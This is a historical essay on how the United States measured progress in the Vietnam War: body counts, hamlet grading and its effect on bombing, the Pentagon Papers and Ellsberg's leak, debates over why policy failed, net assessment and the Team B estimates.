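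The events of 1968 supported the analysts' main point. In the Tet Offensive, which began at the end of January, the enemy attacked cities across the South and fought in the open far more than usual. By the command's count, about 181,000 enemy soldiers died that year, or nearly 3,500 a week. The enemy had therefore passed the supposed crossover point, mostly by his own choice. He responded by replacing many of the dead with northern troops and later by attacking less, and the war lasted seven more years. Even with an accurate estimate of replacements, Westmoreland could not have known whether North Vietnam's leaders would give up when their losses exceeded it.

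### Producing the body count

After a fight, soldiers reported the number of enemy dead to their company, and officers passed the figure up through battalion, brigade and division to Saigon. The enemy carried away many of their dead, and much of the fighting took place at night or in thick jungle. Units therefore estimated deaths from blood trails or the amount of artillery they had fired, and two units could report the same bodies. Because many guerrillas wore ordinary clothes, soldiers could also report a dead farmer as a dead fighter.

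Officers had incentives to report high body counts. Many commanded a battalion for only about six months, and their superiors compared units by body count and by the ratio of enemy to American deaths. Some units gave soldiers extra leave for kills. In 1970 the Army War College questioned more than 400 officers about their profession, and many described pressure to submit false reports, including inflated body counts.

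The retired general Douglas Kinnard later surveyed Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam. Of those who replied, 61 percent said that units often inflated the body count, and about a quarter thought it was accurate within reason. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin 2017) cites his figures on the rules meant to protect civilians. Only 19 percent of the generals said that everyone in the chain of command had followed the rules carefully before the public learned of the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers. Another 15 percent said that commanders had not particularly considered the rules day to day. In 1970 the Army's general counsel examined the accusation that the body count encouraged soldiers to break the rules, and saw "a certain inescapable logic" in it.

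Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta, shows how misleading body counts could be. Between December 1968 and May 1969 the Ninth Infantry Division reported killing nearly 10,900 enemy soldiers but captured only about 750 weapons. Guerrillas did share and hide weapons, but it is hard to explain a ratio of more than 14 bodies to each weapon that way. The Army's inspector general later estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 of the dead may have been civilians.

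The command's total for the whole war may still have been closer to the truth than these stories suggest. It claimed about 950,000 enemy dead between 1965 and 1974, and Pentagon officials thought they should reduce this by about 30 percent. In 1995 the Vietnamese government said that 1.1 million communist fighters had died since 1954. Nobody knows how accurate either figure is, but the enemy plainly suffered enormous losses, so exaggeration alone does not explain why attrition failed.

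### When careers depend on a number

The body count was a proxy for progress toward winning, as the number of finished hamlets had been for loyalty. An inaccurate proxy can still be useful. If every unit had doubled its count, the command could have halved the total and still seen which units and months were better. Such comparisons become unreliable when some people exaggerate more than others.

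A battalion that kills 25 enemy soldiers can report 60 by adding guesses and dead civilians. If its commander is promoted over one whose battalion killed 40 and reported 40, other officers will notice. The next year, the reported total rises although nobody is fighting better, and the figures mainly reflect which commanders are most willing to exaggerate. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government uses it for control.

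The incentive to report high body counts also changed what soldiers did. An officer could raise his count by fighting well, by exaggerating or by killing noncombatants, and the last two were often easier. A researcher who saw only the totals could not tell these apart.

*In Retrospect*, by McNamara and VanDeMark, defends the body count, arguing that a country fighting a war of attrition needs to know what its enemy is losing. It admits that "often the reports were misleading" but insists that "things you can count, you ought to count." That is a fair defense of measuring losses, but it doesn't explain why promotions should have depended on them.

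### The dispute over enemy strength

The command also needed to know how many enemies there were to find the crossover point. In 1966 Samuel Adams, a CIA analyst, read a captured document that listed about 50,000 guerrillas and militia in a single province, Binh Dinh. The command's official list, the order of battle, had fewer than 5,000 there.

By May 1967 the CIA thought enemy forces in South Vietnam probably totaled around 500,000, while the command's figure was just under 300,000. They disagreed about the numbers of guerrillas and supply troops, but mainly about whether to count the part-time militia who defended villages. Westmoreland's officers said the militia were mostly old people, women and teenagers with few weapons. CIA analysts replied that the militia laid mines and booby traps, which caused many American casualties.

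Leaving the militia off the list of enemy forces could be reasonable, but then the command also had to leave them out of the body count. Suppose the command reports 10,000 enemy dead in a month, while 8,000 recruits join the listed units. The enemy force appears to have shrunk by 2,000. But if 3,000 of the dead were militia, the listed units lost only 7,000 men and grew by 1,000.

Concern about publicity made agreement harder. In August General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, cabled that including the militia would raise the total to between 420,000 and 431,000, and worried that the press would draw gloomy conclusions. The CIA gave way in September. The estimate circulated within the government that November gave 223,000 to 248,000 soldiers and guerrillas, listed 75,000 to 85,000 political workers separately, and gave no number for the militia. In his year-end assessment, which appears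 in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 c* and came about a month before the Tet Offensive, Westmoreland said that the enemy had lost control of large parts of the population and had serious trouble recruiting.

In 1982 a CBS documentary accused Westmoreland of deliberately understating enemy strength. He sued, but dropped the case in 1985, shortly before it would have gone to the jury. McNamara and VanDeMark call the accusation mistaken, but accept that the CIA was right about the enemy's staying power. Abrams's cable is strong evidence that the command cared how the figures would look. But CIA analysts knew exactly what the command was leaving out and argued about it for months, so the omissions were not simply a secret kept from Washington.

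### The "McNamara fallacy"

In the early 1970s the pollster Daniel Yankelovich coined the term "McNamara fallacy" for the habit of measuring whatever is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant or nonexistent. In early 1967, McNamara and Rusk announced that communist casualties had risen by 40 to 50 percent in four months and had made the enemy less effective. They then said that serious communist military activity had increased substantially, and the *Chicago Tribune* pointed out that it was hard for both statements to be true.

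McNamara privately considered the enemy's patience. In a memo of October 14, 1966, included in *Key Texts From Pentagon's Vietnam Study*, he advised Johnson to stabilize the number of American troops at a level the United States could maintain indefinitely, so that North Vietnam would see less point in waiting for the Americans to leave.

His analysts went further in their answer to Westmoreland's request. They wrote that North Vietnam had been fighting the Japanese, the French and the Americans for over 25 years, and would wait until dissent forced the United States out. They saw hope only in an equally patient South Vietnamese nationalism, which American troops could not supply. Enthoven still thought the draft paid too little attention to politics and psychology. This concern with what is hard to measure is almost the opposite of the fallacy. The Systems Analysis office used numbers mainly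 to show that the military's own numbers did not support its strategy.

From January 1967 to January 1972 the office also published a regular bulletin and sent about 350 copies of each issue to officials in Washington, Saigon and elsewhere. The bulletin printed rebuttals from the armed services beside its own articles. One official in Saigon thought it was becoming the best analytical periodical he had seen on Vietnam, "though there's not much competition".

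But the analysts sometimes used the body count themselves. In 1968 they relied on this easy number to argue that South Vietnamese units had improved because they were killing more of the enemy, and they converted the improvement into an equivalent number of American units. The Army staff made the better argument. It objected that the analysts had ignored the units' own losses, leadership and different missions, and that the number of enemy killed was not a true measure of effectiveness.

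### Grading the hamlets

Officials wanted to know who controlled the countryside as well as how many fighters were dying there. In 1967 the United States and South Vietnam started the Hamlet Evaluation System, in which American district advisers graded more than 12,000 hamlets every month. They scored each hamlet on 18 items, half on security and half on development, and the average became a letter grade from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Hamlets under Viet Cong control got a V.

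The government counted everyone in A, B and C hamlets as living in relative security. They made up 67 percent of the population at the end of 1967 and about 60 percent after Tet. The Viet Cong could still visit a C hamlet at night, so the percentage depended heavily on which grades officials counted as secure.

RAND's *Item Analysis of the HES (Hamlet Evaluation System)* found that two underlying factors, security and development, accounted for about 95 percent of the variation that the items shared. This consistency does not show that the ratings were accurate, because an adviser who thought a hamlet was safe might mark all nine security items high without checking them. Two studies in 1968 compared the grades with actual conditions and found that they did not always match well.

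The government then hired a consulting firm to design a more objective version. From July 1969, advisers answered 169 factual questions, some monthly and some quarterly, with help from South Vietnamese officials who visited the hamlets, and no longer chose the grades themselves. A computer sorted most of the questions into 19 groups and scored each group using Bayes's rule, a formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

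An example with invented probabilities shows how this worked. The computer starts by giving a hamlet a 20 percent chance of belonging to each of the five grades. The grades are worth 5 points for A down to 1 for E, so the hamlet's expected score is 3. Suppose the chance of a month without an attack is 90 percent in an A hamlet, 80 percent in a B, 60 in a C, 40 in a D and 20 in an E. If the adviser reports no attack, the score rises to 3.6, and if he reports one, it falls to 2.1. The computer repeats the calculation for each answer in the group.

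It then rounded each group's score to a whole number and combined the rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one grade. When it combined two, it averaged them and rounded down. A hamlet with scores of 4.7 and 4.49 therefore got a 5 and a 4, which made it a B. A hamlet with 4.5 and 4.5 got two 5s and an A, although its unrounded average was lower.

The probabilities were partly guesswork. The designers asked officers in the field to estimate them for one of the groups and got widely varying answers. They threw out the most extreme ones and averaged the rest. The advisers did not know the probabilities, which at least made it hard for them to aim for a particular grade.

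Dell and Querubin consider the revised system reasonable but noisy, and find that large changes in the scores followed real changes in security. David Donovan, a former adviser, wrote that overworked advisers filled in the forms hastily or gave them to subordinates, and improved the answers over time to suggest progress. Advisers probably did rush or delegate the forms in many places, but Dell and Querubin point out that the scores tended to get worse in the period they studied, which steady inflation would not produce. The historian Gregory Daddis thinks the larger failing was that officials relied on the totals without asking carefully what they implied for policy.

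The system also collected no detailed answers from hamlets the Viet Cong controlled, which made up about 3 percent of the monthly records. Like Gouré's interviews with prisoners, it provided the least information about the people the Americans most needed to understand. Hamlet grades were also of little use in predicting how South Vietnam would do against the tanks and heavy artillery used to capture Saigon in 1975.

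### What the scores revealed about bombing

Researchers have since used the hamlet data to test claims that officials debated but could not test. In 2009 the political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher found in the data that the Viet Cong killed or abducted selected individuals mostly in places they controlled strongly but not completely, where they had informers and still had rivals to remove.

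The Cornell Daily Sun's *Study Aerial Bombing Ineffective for U.S. in Vietnam Conflict* (2011) describes a later project in which Kocher, Kalyvas and Thomas Pepinsky examined hamlets bombed in September 1969. They found that bombing increased Viet Cong influence in the following months. Planners bombed places where the Viet Cong were already strong, so simply comparing bombed and unbombed hamlets would prove little. The researchers tried to correct for this by using each hamlet's rating in July and August to predict where the bombs fell. Dell and Querubin object that a hamlet's August rating is also likely to affect its October rating, whether or not it is bombed.

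Dell and Querubin's solution relies on the rounding of security scores. Air Force planners considered security grades when they chose targets, but they saw only the final, rounded grades. A hamlet just below a cutoff got a worse grade than a nearly identical one just above it. Dell and Querubin recovered the old probability tables, recalculated the unrounded scores and compared hamlets on either side of the cutoffs.

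In the quarter after the computer assigned a grade, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a cutoff than for those just above it, against an average of 28 percent. Before the grade, the two groups had similar levels of bombing and Viet Cong activity. Dell and Querubin found no sign that ground troops responded to the grades. Most tellingly, the grades made no difference to bombing in 1969, when the computer calculated them but nobody sent them to planners.

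They then estimated what happened when a hamlet went from no strikes to the average number over the rest of the American war:

- The chance that its village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad rose by 27 percentage points, against an average of 38 percent.
- The chance that the Viet Cong's political organization was active there rose by 25 points.
- The chance of a Viet Cong attack on officials, local forces or civilians rose by 9 points.
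- The chance that the local government collected taxes fell by 25 points.
- Access to primary school fell by 16 points.

Few people moved away, although some strategists had argued that bombing would drive peasants into cities, where the government could control them more easily. The most likely explanation is that bombs often hit civilians and gave their neighbors a reason to help the Viet Cong.

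The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The cutoff changed the frequency of strikes by only about 4 or 5 percentage points, and the calculation scales this up to an average of 26 percent. For the guerrilla squad, the statistical margin runs from about 5 points to nearly 50. The results also apply only to strikes that planners ordered because of a low grade, not to those based on good intelligence about a particular target. Many of the outcomes come from the same questionnaire as the scores, though military records and opinion surveys show a similar pattern.

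Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets along the boundary between the northernmost military region, where the Marines were in charge, and the Army's region to the south. The Marines put small units in villages and spent more effort on schools, clinics and local militia, while the Army relied more on heavy firepower. Hamlets on the Marine side had fewer Viet Cong attacks and better public services, and their residents thought better of the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. Other differences between the two services may explain part of these results.

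A low grade also brought more strikes, which made the hamlet less secure and lowered its grade the next quarter, bringing still more strikes. An analyst in 1971 could in principle have discovered this by comparing hamlets on either side of a grade cutoff, a method psychologists had published in 1960. But the comparison required the unrounded scores, which the computer did not print or save.

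## The Pentagon Papers and the dispute over what had failed, 1967 to 1979

When his analysts disputed Westmoreland's troop projections in 1967, Robert McNamara had already doubted for more than a year that the United States could win. In *Misadventure Revisited*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1983) cites McNamara's private estimate from late 1965 that the war might need 600,000 American troops by 1967, more than the country ever sent. McNamara admitted that even this number "will not guarantee success". In 1967 he privately urged President Johnson to stop bombing the North and to limit the number of troops. He kept defending the war in public until he left the Pentagon in February 1968 to run the World Bank.

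On June 17, 1967, McNamara ordered a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam since the Second World War. He later said he wanted to leave a record for scholars, though POV's *In Context* notes that people still argue about his motive. Leslie Gelb, a Pentagon official, directed the work under Morton Halperin, a deputy assistant secretary. McNamara's only guidance was that the studies be "encyclopedic and objective".

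Gelb described the result in a covering letter, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Final Report, OSD Vietnam Task Force* (1969). He had expected six people to finish in three months, but it took 36 people a year and a half. They stayed four months on average, so several people worked in turn on most of the studies. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pentagon Papers*, a quarter of the writers were civilian officials, a quarter were scholars, and most of the others were military officers. They produced 37 studies and 15 collections of documents, about 7,000 pages in all.

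Gelb's team could not interview the decision-makers and had no access to White House files. Halperin later said that these restrictions were partly meant to keep Walt Rostow, by then Johnson's national security adviser, from learning about the project. Gelb warned that working only from documents was bound to produce distortions. The history was therefore a good source for what advisers wrote to presidents but a poor one for what presidents thought, the subject of most of the later dispute.

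### Ellsberg and the copy at RAND

Daniel Ellsberg had become known for a puzzle about choice. In it, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than black, which implies they think fewer than 30 balls are black. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than "red or yellow", which implies they think more than 30 are black. No set of probabilities fits both choices, although under the standard theory of rational decision, one should.

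Daniel Ellsberg supported the war at first. In 1964 he became an assistant to John McNaughton at the Pentagon and helped plan the escalation. He then went to Vietnam for the State Department to evaluate efforts to secure the countryside. After he returned in 1967, Gelb and Halperin recruited him to work for several months on the secret history of the war, for which he studied Kennedy's decisions of 1961.

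Ellsberg was back at RAND in January 1969 when Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's new national security adviser, asked RAND for a list of questions about the war. Ellsberg drafted questions that he expected the agencies to answer differently, according to UMass Amherst's *Travels with Vann*, and they did. The optimistic agencies' assumptions implied that it would take 8.3 years to bring the rest of the population under Saigon's control, and the pessimistic agencies' assumptions implied 13.4 years.

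A set of the secret history had just arrived at RAND. Halperin testified at the trial documented in Famous Trials' *United States v Daniel Ellsberg and Anthony Russo* that he and Henry Rowen, RAND's president, had agreed by telephone that the institute would store it in a top secret safe. Nobody entered the volumes in RAND's register of top secret papers or gave them control numbers, although its security manual required both. Gelb was reluctant to let Ellsberg read them, but Halperin spoke up for him. On March 3, 1969, Ellsberg signed a receipt promising not to reproduce any part of them.

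Ellsberg read the whole study that year and concluded that the war had been wrong from the beginning. He explained why to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in May 1970, in testimony he reprinted in *Papers on the War* (Ellsberg, 1972). Five presidents had claimed to support the right of the Vietnamese to choose their own government. But the official objective of March 1964 was an "independent, non-Communist South Vietnam", and policy papers of the 1950s had opposed a communist government "by whatever means" it came to power, including elections. Officials also knew that most South Vietnamese did not support the governments the United States was backing.

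In October 1969 Ellsberg and five colleagues wrote to newspapers calling for the United States to withdraw within a year. The letter angered most of RAND. In *Roundtable on Mai Elliott. RAND in Southeast Asia* (Martini, Brigham and colleagues, 2010), the historian Marilyn Young describes how other staff compared RAND's duty to the government to a lawyer's duty to a client, and accused the signers of endangering RAND's Air Force funding. Four researchers published a reply opposing withdrawal. The historian Edwin Moise points out that the signers of the first letter had done considerably more work on Vietnam than those who answered it.

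### The leak and what it cost

That same month Ellsberg began photocopying the study at night with Anthony Russo, a former RAND colleague who had pressed him to make it public. He first took it to Congress. Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, accepted copies but would not release them, and in early 1971 Senator George McGovern also declined. Ellsberg then turned to Neil Sheehan, a reporter at the *New York Times*. According to The Intercept (2023), Sheehan had the papers by March 23 and had lied to Ellsberg to get them.

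The *Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers on June 13, 1971. After three installments the Nixon administration won a court order halting publication, and Ellsberg passed copies to other newspapers. He surrendered in Boston on June 28. Two days later the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not justified blocking publication in advance.

Ellsberg and Russo faced charges of theft, conspiracy and espionage, with possible sentences of 115 and 35 years. Russo also spent 47 days in jail for contempt, according to The Nation's *The Secret Origins of the CIA’s Torture Program*. In May 1973 the judge dismissed all the charges after learning that a secret White House unit had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist and that the government had lost records of wiretaps. Members of the same unit had organized the Watergate break-in, which eventually led to Nixon's resignation.

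The leak nearly closed RAND. In *Newton Minow recalls what happened to Rand*, Minow writes that he had chaired its board for only a few weeks when the Defense Department announced it was canceling RAND's security clearance. He flew to Washington to plead with David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense. RAND survived, but Rowen, who had been Ellsberg's friend and mentor, announced his resignation in November. The leak was probably not the only cause, since some board members and military clients already disliked his interest in social policy. As military budgets shrank, RAND did more work in the 1970s on civilian subjects such as health insurance.

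RAND depended on officials trusting it with secrets even when its analysts disagreed with them. Ellsberg could warn the public only by breaking that trust, and it is far from clear that a machine adviser could do the same. Other RAND analysts, including some who also opposed the war, worked under more suspicion afterward.

### Three decisions

The documents showed that presidents had received many pessimistic assessments. In late 1961, after visiting South Vietnam, Rostow and General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, proposed in a report to him that the United States send about 8,000 troops. McNamara and the Joint Chiefs warned that 8,000 would probably not be decisive and that the United States might eventually need about 205,000. Kennedy sent more advisers and equipment but no combat units. The number of advisers rose from 948 in November to 2,646 in January. When a reporter asked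 that month whether American troops were in combat in Vietnam, Kennedy said no, although American airmen had begun flying combat missions with Vietnamese trainees aboard.

In July 1965 Westmoreland wanted about 175,000 troops by the end of the year. McNamara thought the plan had a good chance of producing an acceptable outcome. George Ball doubted that even 500,000 troops would win. The commandant of the Marine Corps told Johnson that the war would take five years and 500,000 men. Johnson approved the plan but announced an increase to only 125,000, with more to follow as needed. He refused to call up the reserves and told reporters that the decision implied no change in policy. By the end of the year, 184,000 American troops were in South Vietnam.

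In 1967, Westmoreland and General Earle Wheeler told Johnson that the war would remain an indecisive "meat-grinder" at existing troop levels. They thought it could last three more years with another 95,000 men, or two with another 195,000. McNamara's analysts had estimated more than ten years, even with roughly the larger of those forces. Johnson approved 55,000 more men. In November he brought Westmoreland home to reassure the public, and Westmoreland told the National Press Club that the end was beginning to come into view.

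In each case the president chose less than his most ambitious advisers wanted, after hearing that it might not be enough, and the public heard a more hopeful account. But not all the advisers predicted failure. McNamara was fairly hopeful in 1965, and in 1967 Westmoreland gave a date by which more troops might end the war.

### The quagmire

Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a historian who had worked in Kennedy's White House, gave the best-known early explanation in *The Bitter Heritage* (1966). He argued that officials had led the country into a swamp through a series of small steps, each of which they reasonably thought would be the last, and that the result was a tragedy without villains. On this account, advice failed because it relied on overly optimistic reports from Saigon, which presidents believed.

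The view that presidents expected each step in Vietnam to be the last doesn't fit November 1961 or July 1965, when advisers told the president that the step he was considering would probably not be the last. It fits the years in between better. In October 1963 the White House announced that 1,000 military advisers would come home by the end of the year and that most of the American task would be over by the end of 1965. McNamara had based this forecast partly on reports about the strategic hamlets that were badly wrong.

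Schlesinger revised his argument in 1971, putting more weight on ignorance and muddle. Gelb replied in *The New York Review of Books* that Schlesinger was confusing progress with success. Many memos described things as getting better, but few described the war as nearly won. Gelb conceded that there had been plenty of real optimism and thought leaders had "plowed on with a mixture of hope and doom".

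### The stalemate machine

Ellsberg published his explanation in 1971, before the leak, and revised it for *Papers on the War*. He suggested that presidents had behaved as if they followed a few rules during a crisis:

- Do not lose South Vietnam to the communists, or appear likely to, before the next election.
- Avoid ten drastic actions unless the first rule requires them. The list runs roughly from bombing South Vietnam or Laos, through bombing the North and sending combat troops, to invading the North and using nuclear weapons.
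- When defeat seems likely within six months, take the mildest of these actions that will prevent it.

North Vietnam matched each escalation, as the intelligence agencies had predicted, so each crisis led to another at a higher level of violence. After each escalation the people running the new programs sent back good news, and officials began to believe it. Ellsberg therefore explained the false optimism of 1963 as a result of escalation, whereas Schlesinger had treated optimism as its cause.

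Ellsberg's rules fit all three decisions. Kennedy withheld combat troops while advisers seemed enough. Johnson sent them when South Vietnam was close to collapse but avoided calling up the reserves, a step further down the list. However, Ellsberg wrote the rules after the events and allowed some items to change places, so the fit is weaker evidence for the rules than it seems.

The election rule explains 1965 less well. Johnson had just won by a landslide and did not have to face voters for almost four years. In February, Vice President Hubert Humphrey told him that 1965 was the year when getting out would carry the least political risk. If elections were the main concern, Johnson should have been more willing to leave then than at any other time. Betts gives a broader political motive that fits better. Johnson feared that an attack from the right for "selling out" Vietnam would wreck his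 domestic program, and such an attack could come in any year.

Ellsberg (1999) later described the reasoning behind such choices more formally in *The Desperate Proposal Pattern*. He wrote that a leader facing certain defeat in the short run may act as though only two outcomes exist, victory, valued at 1, and defeat, valued at 0. If escalation has a 10 percent chance of success and withdrawal means certain defeat, escalation is worth 0.1 and withdrawal 0, so the leader escalates whatever the other consequences.

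A leader weighing the consequences might value success at 0, defeat now at −100 and defeat after a long war at −150. Escalation with a 10 percent chance of success would then have an expected value of 0.9 × −150, or −135, so he should accept defeat now. He should escalate only if the chance of success is better than one in three. Most of the range McGeorge Bundy gave for the bombing's chance of success, 25 to 75 percent, is above that, so with these invented values even a careful leader might have tried bombing.

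If Ellsberg is right, the advice was often sound and the president overrode it. Better forecasts would have changed little, because he already expected a stalemate and preferred it to losing.

### Whether the system worked

Gelb agreed with Ellsberg that presidents did the minimum they thought necessary, but he disagreed about why. He thought they were mainly trying to protect American prestige and prevent a larger war elsewhere, and that most Americans shared their beliefs. He pointed out that Ellsberg had held those beliefs well into 1967.

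Gelb developed this view with Betts in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979), which argues that American policy failed although the system for making decisions worked. They gave three reasons. The government had consistently pursued the agreed goal of containing communism. Presidents had compromised between competing opinions and stayed near the center. Presidents had also considered nearly every view and made nearly all the important decisions without illusions about the odds of success.

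The second claim rests partly on polls. Gelb and Betts found that until 1968, people who wanted to end the war by escalating outnumbered those who would accept a communist victory. But the public formed these opinions without knowing what the government expected. In July 1965, voters did not know about the warning that the war could take five years and 500,000 men. Gelb later conceded that there had been deceptions but maintained that most people supported the war because they believed in the cause. He is probably right about 1965, though no poll could show how long support would have lasted if voters had known the estimates.

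The third claim fits the three decisions fairly well, since Johnson heard both Ball's objections and the Marine commandant's estimate before he sent the troops. It fits the 1964 war games less well, because their results may never have reached him. Gelb wrote in 1971 that leaders had calculated the imagined costs of losing but not the real costs of "winning". His book with Betts says that officials did measure the possible costs, but McNamara's estimate of 600,000 men came only after the July decision.

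On this explanation, the failure lay in the question advisers were answering. They kept working out how to prevent a communist victory at a tolerable cost, and hardly anyone in authority asked whether preventing it was worth a war. Gelb wrote that anti-communism was an article of faith, so almost nobody seriously debated it.

At least one agency did examine the goal. In 1964 Johnson asked the CIA whether the rest of Southeast Asia would necessarily fall if Laos and South Vietnam did. Its Board of National Estimates replied that no country in the region, except possibly Cambodia, was likely to fall quickly as a result, although the loss would badly damage American prestige. Johnson had this advice a year before he sent the troops, but it made little difference. In 1967 he sent Clark Clifford, an old friend and adviser, to ask American allies in the region for more troops. Clifford found them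 so unworried that he began to doubt the war. He replaced McNamara the next year.

Betts blamed democracy for some of this, because leaders who answer to voters find it hard to accept a disaster now to avoid a larger one later. But he and Gelb added that a president with less to fear from the public could as easily have escalated further as left Vietnam.

### Whether the advisers mattered

The historian Bruce Kuklick later claimed that officials mostly used experts to justify their decisions, which fits much of what happened at RAND. Zasloff and Donnell's report on the Viet Cong stunned the officers who heard it but changed nothing, partly because it offered Johnson no alternative to escalation. When Gouré produced more encouraging findings, RAND's budget for research in Vietnam rose almost immediately from $100,000 to $1 million, much of it from the Air Force.

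Young describes two cases that are harder to explain any other way. In 1966 the RAND analyst David Mozingo wrote a paper that anticipated North Vietnam's ability to launch an offensive in the South. Reviewers held it up until after the Tet Offensive, when RAND released it to show that the organization had known all along. In April 1970 Stephen Hosmer, also at RAND, predicted a "bloodbath" if the communists won. Colleagues thought his reasoning deeply flawed, but the Pentagon declassified the report within a month and gave it to the press.

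Kuklick's claim fits the three decisions less well. Rostow co-wrote the 1961 proposal, but Kennedy rejected its main recommendation, so his advice neither guided policy nor justified it. In 1967 McNamara already wanted to resist Westmoreland's request, but without the Systems Analysis office's calculations he would have had little to set against the general's estimates.

The dispute also concerned whether the intellectuals' model was faulty. Betts thought limited war theory, the idea of using measured force to make an opponent negotiate, had been especially important, and he named Schelling as one of its chief academic proponents. In his view, its users had badly underestimated North Vietnam's determination and overestimated the room for compromise. Ellsberg had disagreed at a 1968 conference on the lessons of the war, arguing that the 1965 escalation followed from an American way of war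 that relied on bombing and shelling (*Some Lessons from Failure in Vietnam*, 1969). Albert Wohlstetter warned the same conference that the worst disaster of Vietnam might be the lessons people drew from it (*On Vietnam and Bureaucracy*, 1968).

Betts's argument is stronger for the bombing of North Vietnam, which began gradually because officials hoped to bargain, while Ellsberg's is stronger for the ground war in the South, which American commanders fought with heavy firepower and little interest in bargaining. Neither argument explains much about Johnson's decision to send troops in July 1965, which he made because South Vietnam was about to lose.

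## Competing assessments and automated war games, 1973 to 1990

Systems analysis lost much of its standing after Vietnam, but the Pentagon still had to judge how American forces compared with those of the Soviet Union, which by then had more intercontinental missiles. Some former RAND analysts thought earlier analysts had studied the opponent too little. McNamara's staff had calculated how many warheads would destroy half of Soviet industry without learning whether Soviet leaders thought about war in those terms, and the planners of Rolling Thunder had guessed what Ho Chi Minh valued.

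### Net assessment

Andrew Marshall, an economist by training, spent his career comparing the two sides. As Schutte (2015) recounts in *Casting Net Assessment*, he joined RAND in 1949, worked for Henry Kissinger at the White House in the early 1970s, and became director of the Pentagon's new Office of Net Assessment in October 1973. He stayed until 2015. Net assessment had gone badly at the White House. In *Program for National Net Assessment*, a memo from early 1973, a National Security Council staff member complained of bureaucratic obstacles and proposed giving up unless a well-organized effort could start within a couple of months.

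In 1972 Marshall defined net assessment as a careful comparison of American weapons, forces and policies with those of other countries. It covered doctrine, training, logistics, and how each side designed and bought its equipment. These factors can matter more than the number of weapons. For example, an army with 2,000 tanks has a two-to-one lead over an army with 1,000. If repair crews can keep only 45 percent of the larger army's tanks running after a week, but 80 percent of the smaller army's, that lead shrinks to 900 against 800.

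Marshall kept the systems analysts' interest in costs and in how an opponent would respond. But he distrusted any single criterion, and he did not assume that the Soviet government would choose forces as an economist would. At RAND he had come to think that forecasts of Soviet missiles went wrong partly because analysts asked what would make strategic sense instead of studying how Soviet military organizations behaved.

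Marshall's method could reverse an earlier answer. Suppose a force of bombers costs $20 billion, and missiles that can destroy the same targets cost $12 billion. McNamara's analysts would have chosen the missiles. But if the bombers led the Soviet Union to spend another $15 billion on air defenses, money it might otherwise have spent on its own missiles, the extra $8 billion could be well spent. In the 1970s, Marshall made this kind of argument for keeping bombers. The argument depends on what the Soviet Union would have done without the American bombers, which nobody could observe.

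Andrew Marshall meant his assessments to be diagnoses, without recommendations about the size or makeup of American forces. This kept his office out of the budget fights that had set officers against McNamara's analysts. It also left the choice of aims to officials, whereas under McNamara the analysts' threshold for assured destruction had made a political judgment look like a technical finding.

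The work was not neutral even though it withheld recommendations, because choosing which problems to study also influences the response to them. According to *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall*, a hostile review in The National Interest, Marshall admitted that net assessment could not give clear predictions or concrete advice, yet he consistently wanted the country to prepare for a long rivalry with the Soviet Union. His office also funded outside research and, according to the review, supplied about 40 percent of the budget of a research center whose members wrote an admiring book about him. The assessments were mostly secret, so they were as hard for outsiders to check as the bomber studies.

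Marshall was probably right about the strain that military spending put on the Soviet economy. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the military's share of Soviet output, from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent, and Marshall thought even that was too low. The CIA raised its estimate mostly because it learned that Soviet weapons cost more than it had believed, not because it found more of them. An analyst could take the new figure as a sign of Soviet determination or of an economy that could not sustain such spending for long.

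### Team B

Marshall depended on the CIA for most of his information about Soviet forces, and some outsiders thought its estimates were too optimistic. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter showed that American forecasts of Soviet missiles in the 1960s had usually been too low. The president's advisory board on intelligence then proposed that outside experts study the CIA's secret evidence and write a competing estimate. William Colby, the director of the CIA, declined, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

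The three outside panels studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, defenses against low-flying aircraft, and Soviet strategic aims. The third became famous, and it is the panel people usually mean by Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired it. Its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, a veteran official who thought the United States was falling behind; Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's own intelligence agency; and Paul Wolfowitz, a former student of Wohlstetter's. The panel acknowledged in its report that the organizers had deliberately picked analysts "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the intelligence agencies did.

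Pipes and his colleagues accused the CIA of "mirror-imaging", meaning that its analysts counted weapons and assumed Soviet leaders shared American ideas about deterrence. They concluded that Soviet leaders wanted military superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. The criticism had some merit, since Soviet military writers did discuss how to fight such a war. But planning to fight a war if it comes doesn't mean expecting to win it or wanting to start it.

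The panel's weapons estimates have proved inaccurate. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. It also found no evidence that the Soviets had a working system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, but it found this absence hard to understand and suggested that they might already have deployed one.

Finding nothing should have made the panel less confident that the system existed. Suppose the experts initially give it a 30 percent chance of existing, and American intelligence would have had a 60 percent chance of noticing it. After a search that finds nothing, the probability should fall to

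(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 0.15

The estimate can stay at 30 percent only if intelligence had no chance of noticing the system, in which case the search provides no evidence either way.

In 1989 CIA analysts reviewed the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 and found that every one had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernize its long-range nuclear forces. Team B had therefore pushed the CIA to correct its underestimates of the 1960s when the agency was already overestimating. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst and diplomat, later judged that nearly all of Team B's specific criticisms had been wrong, and that the wrong ones had all overstated the danger.

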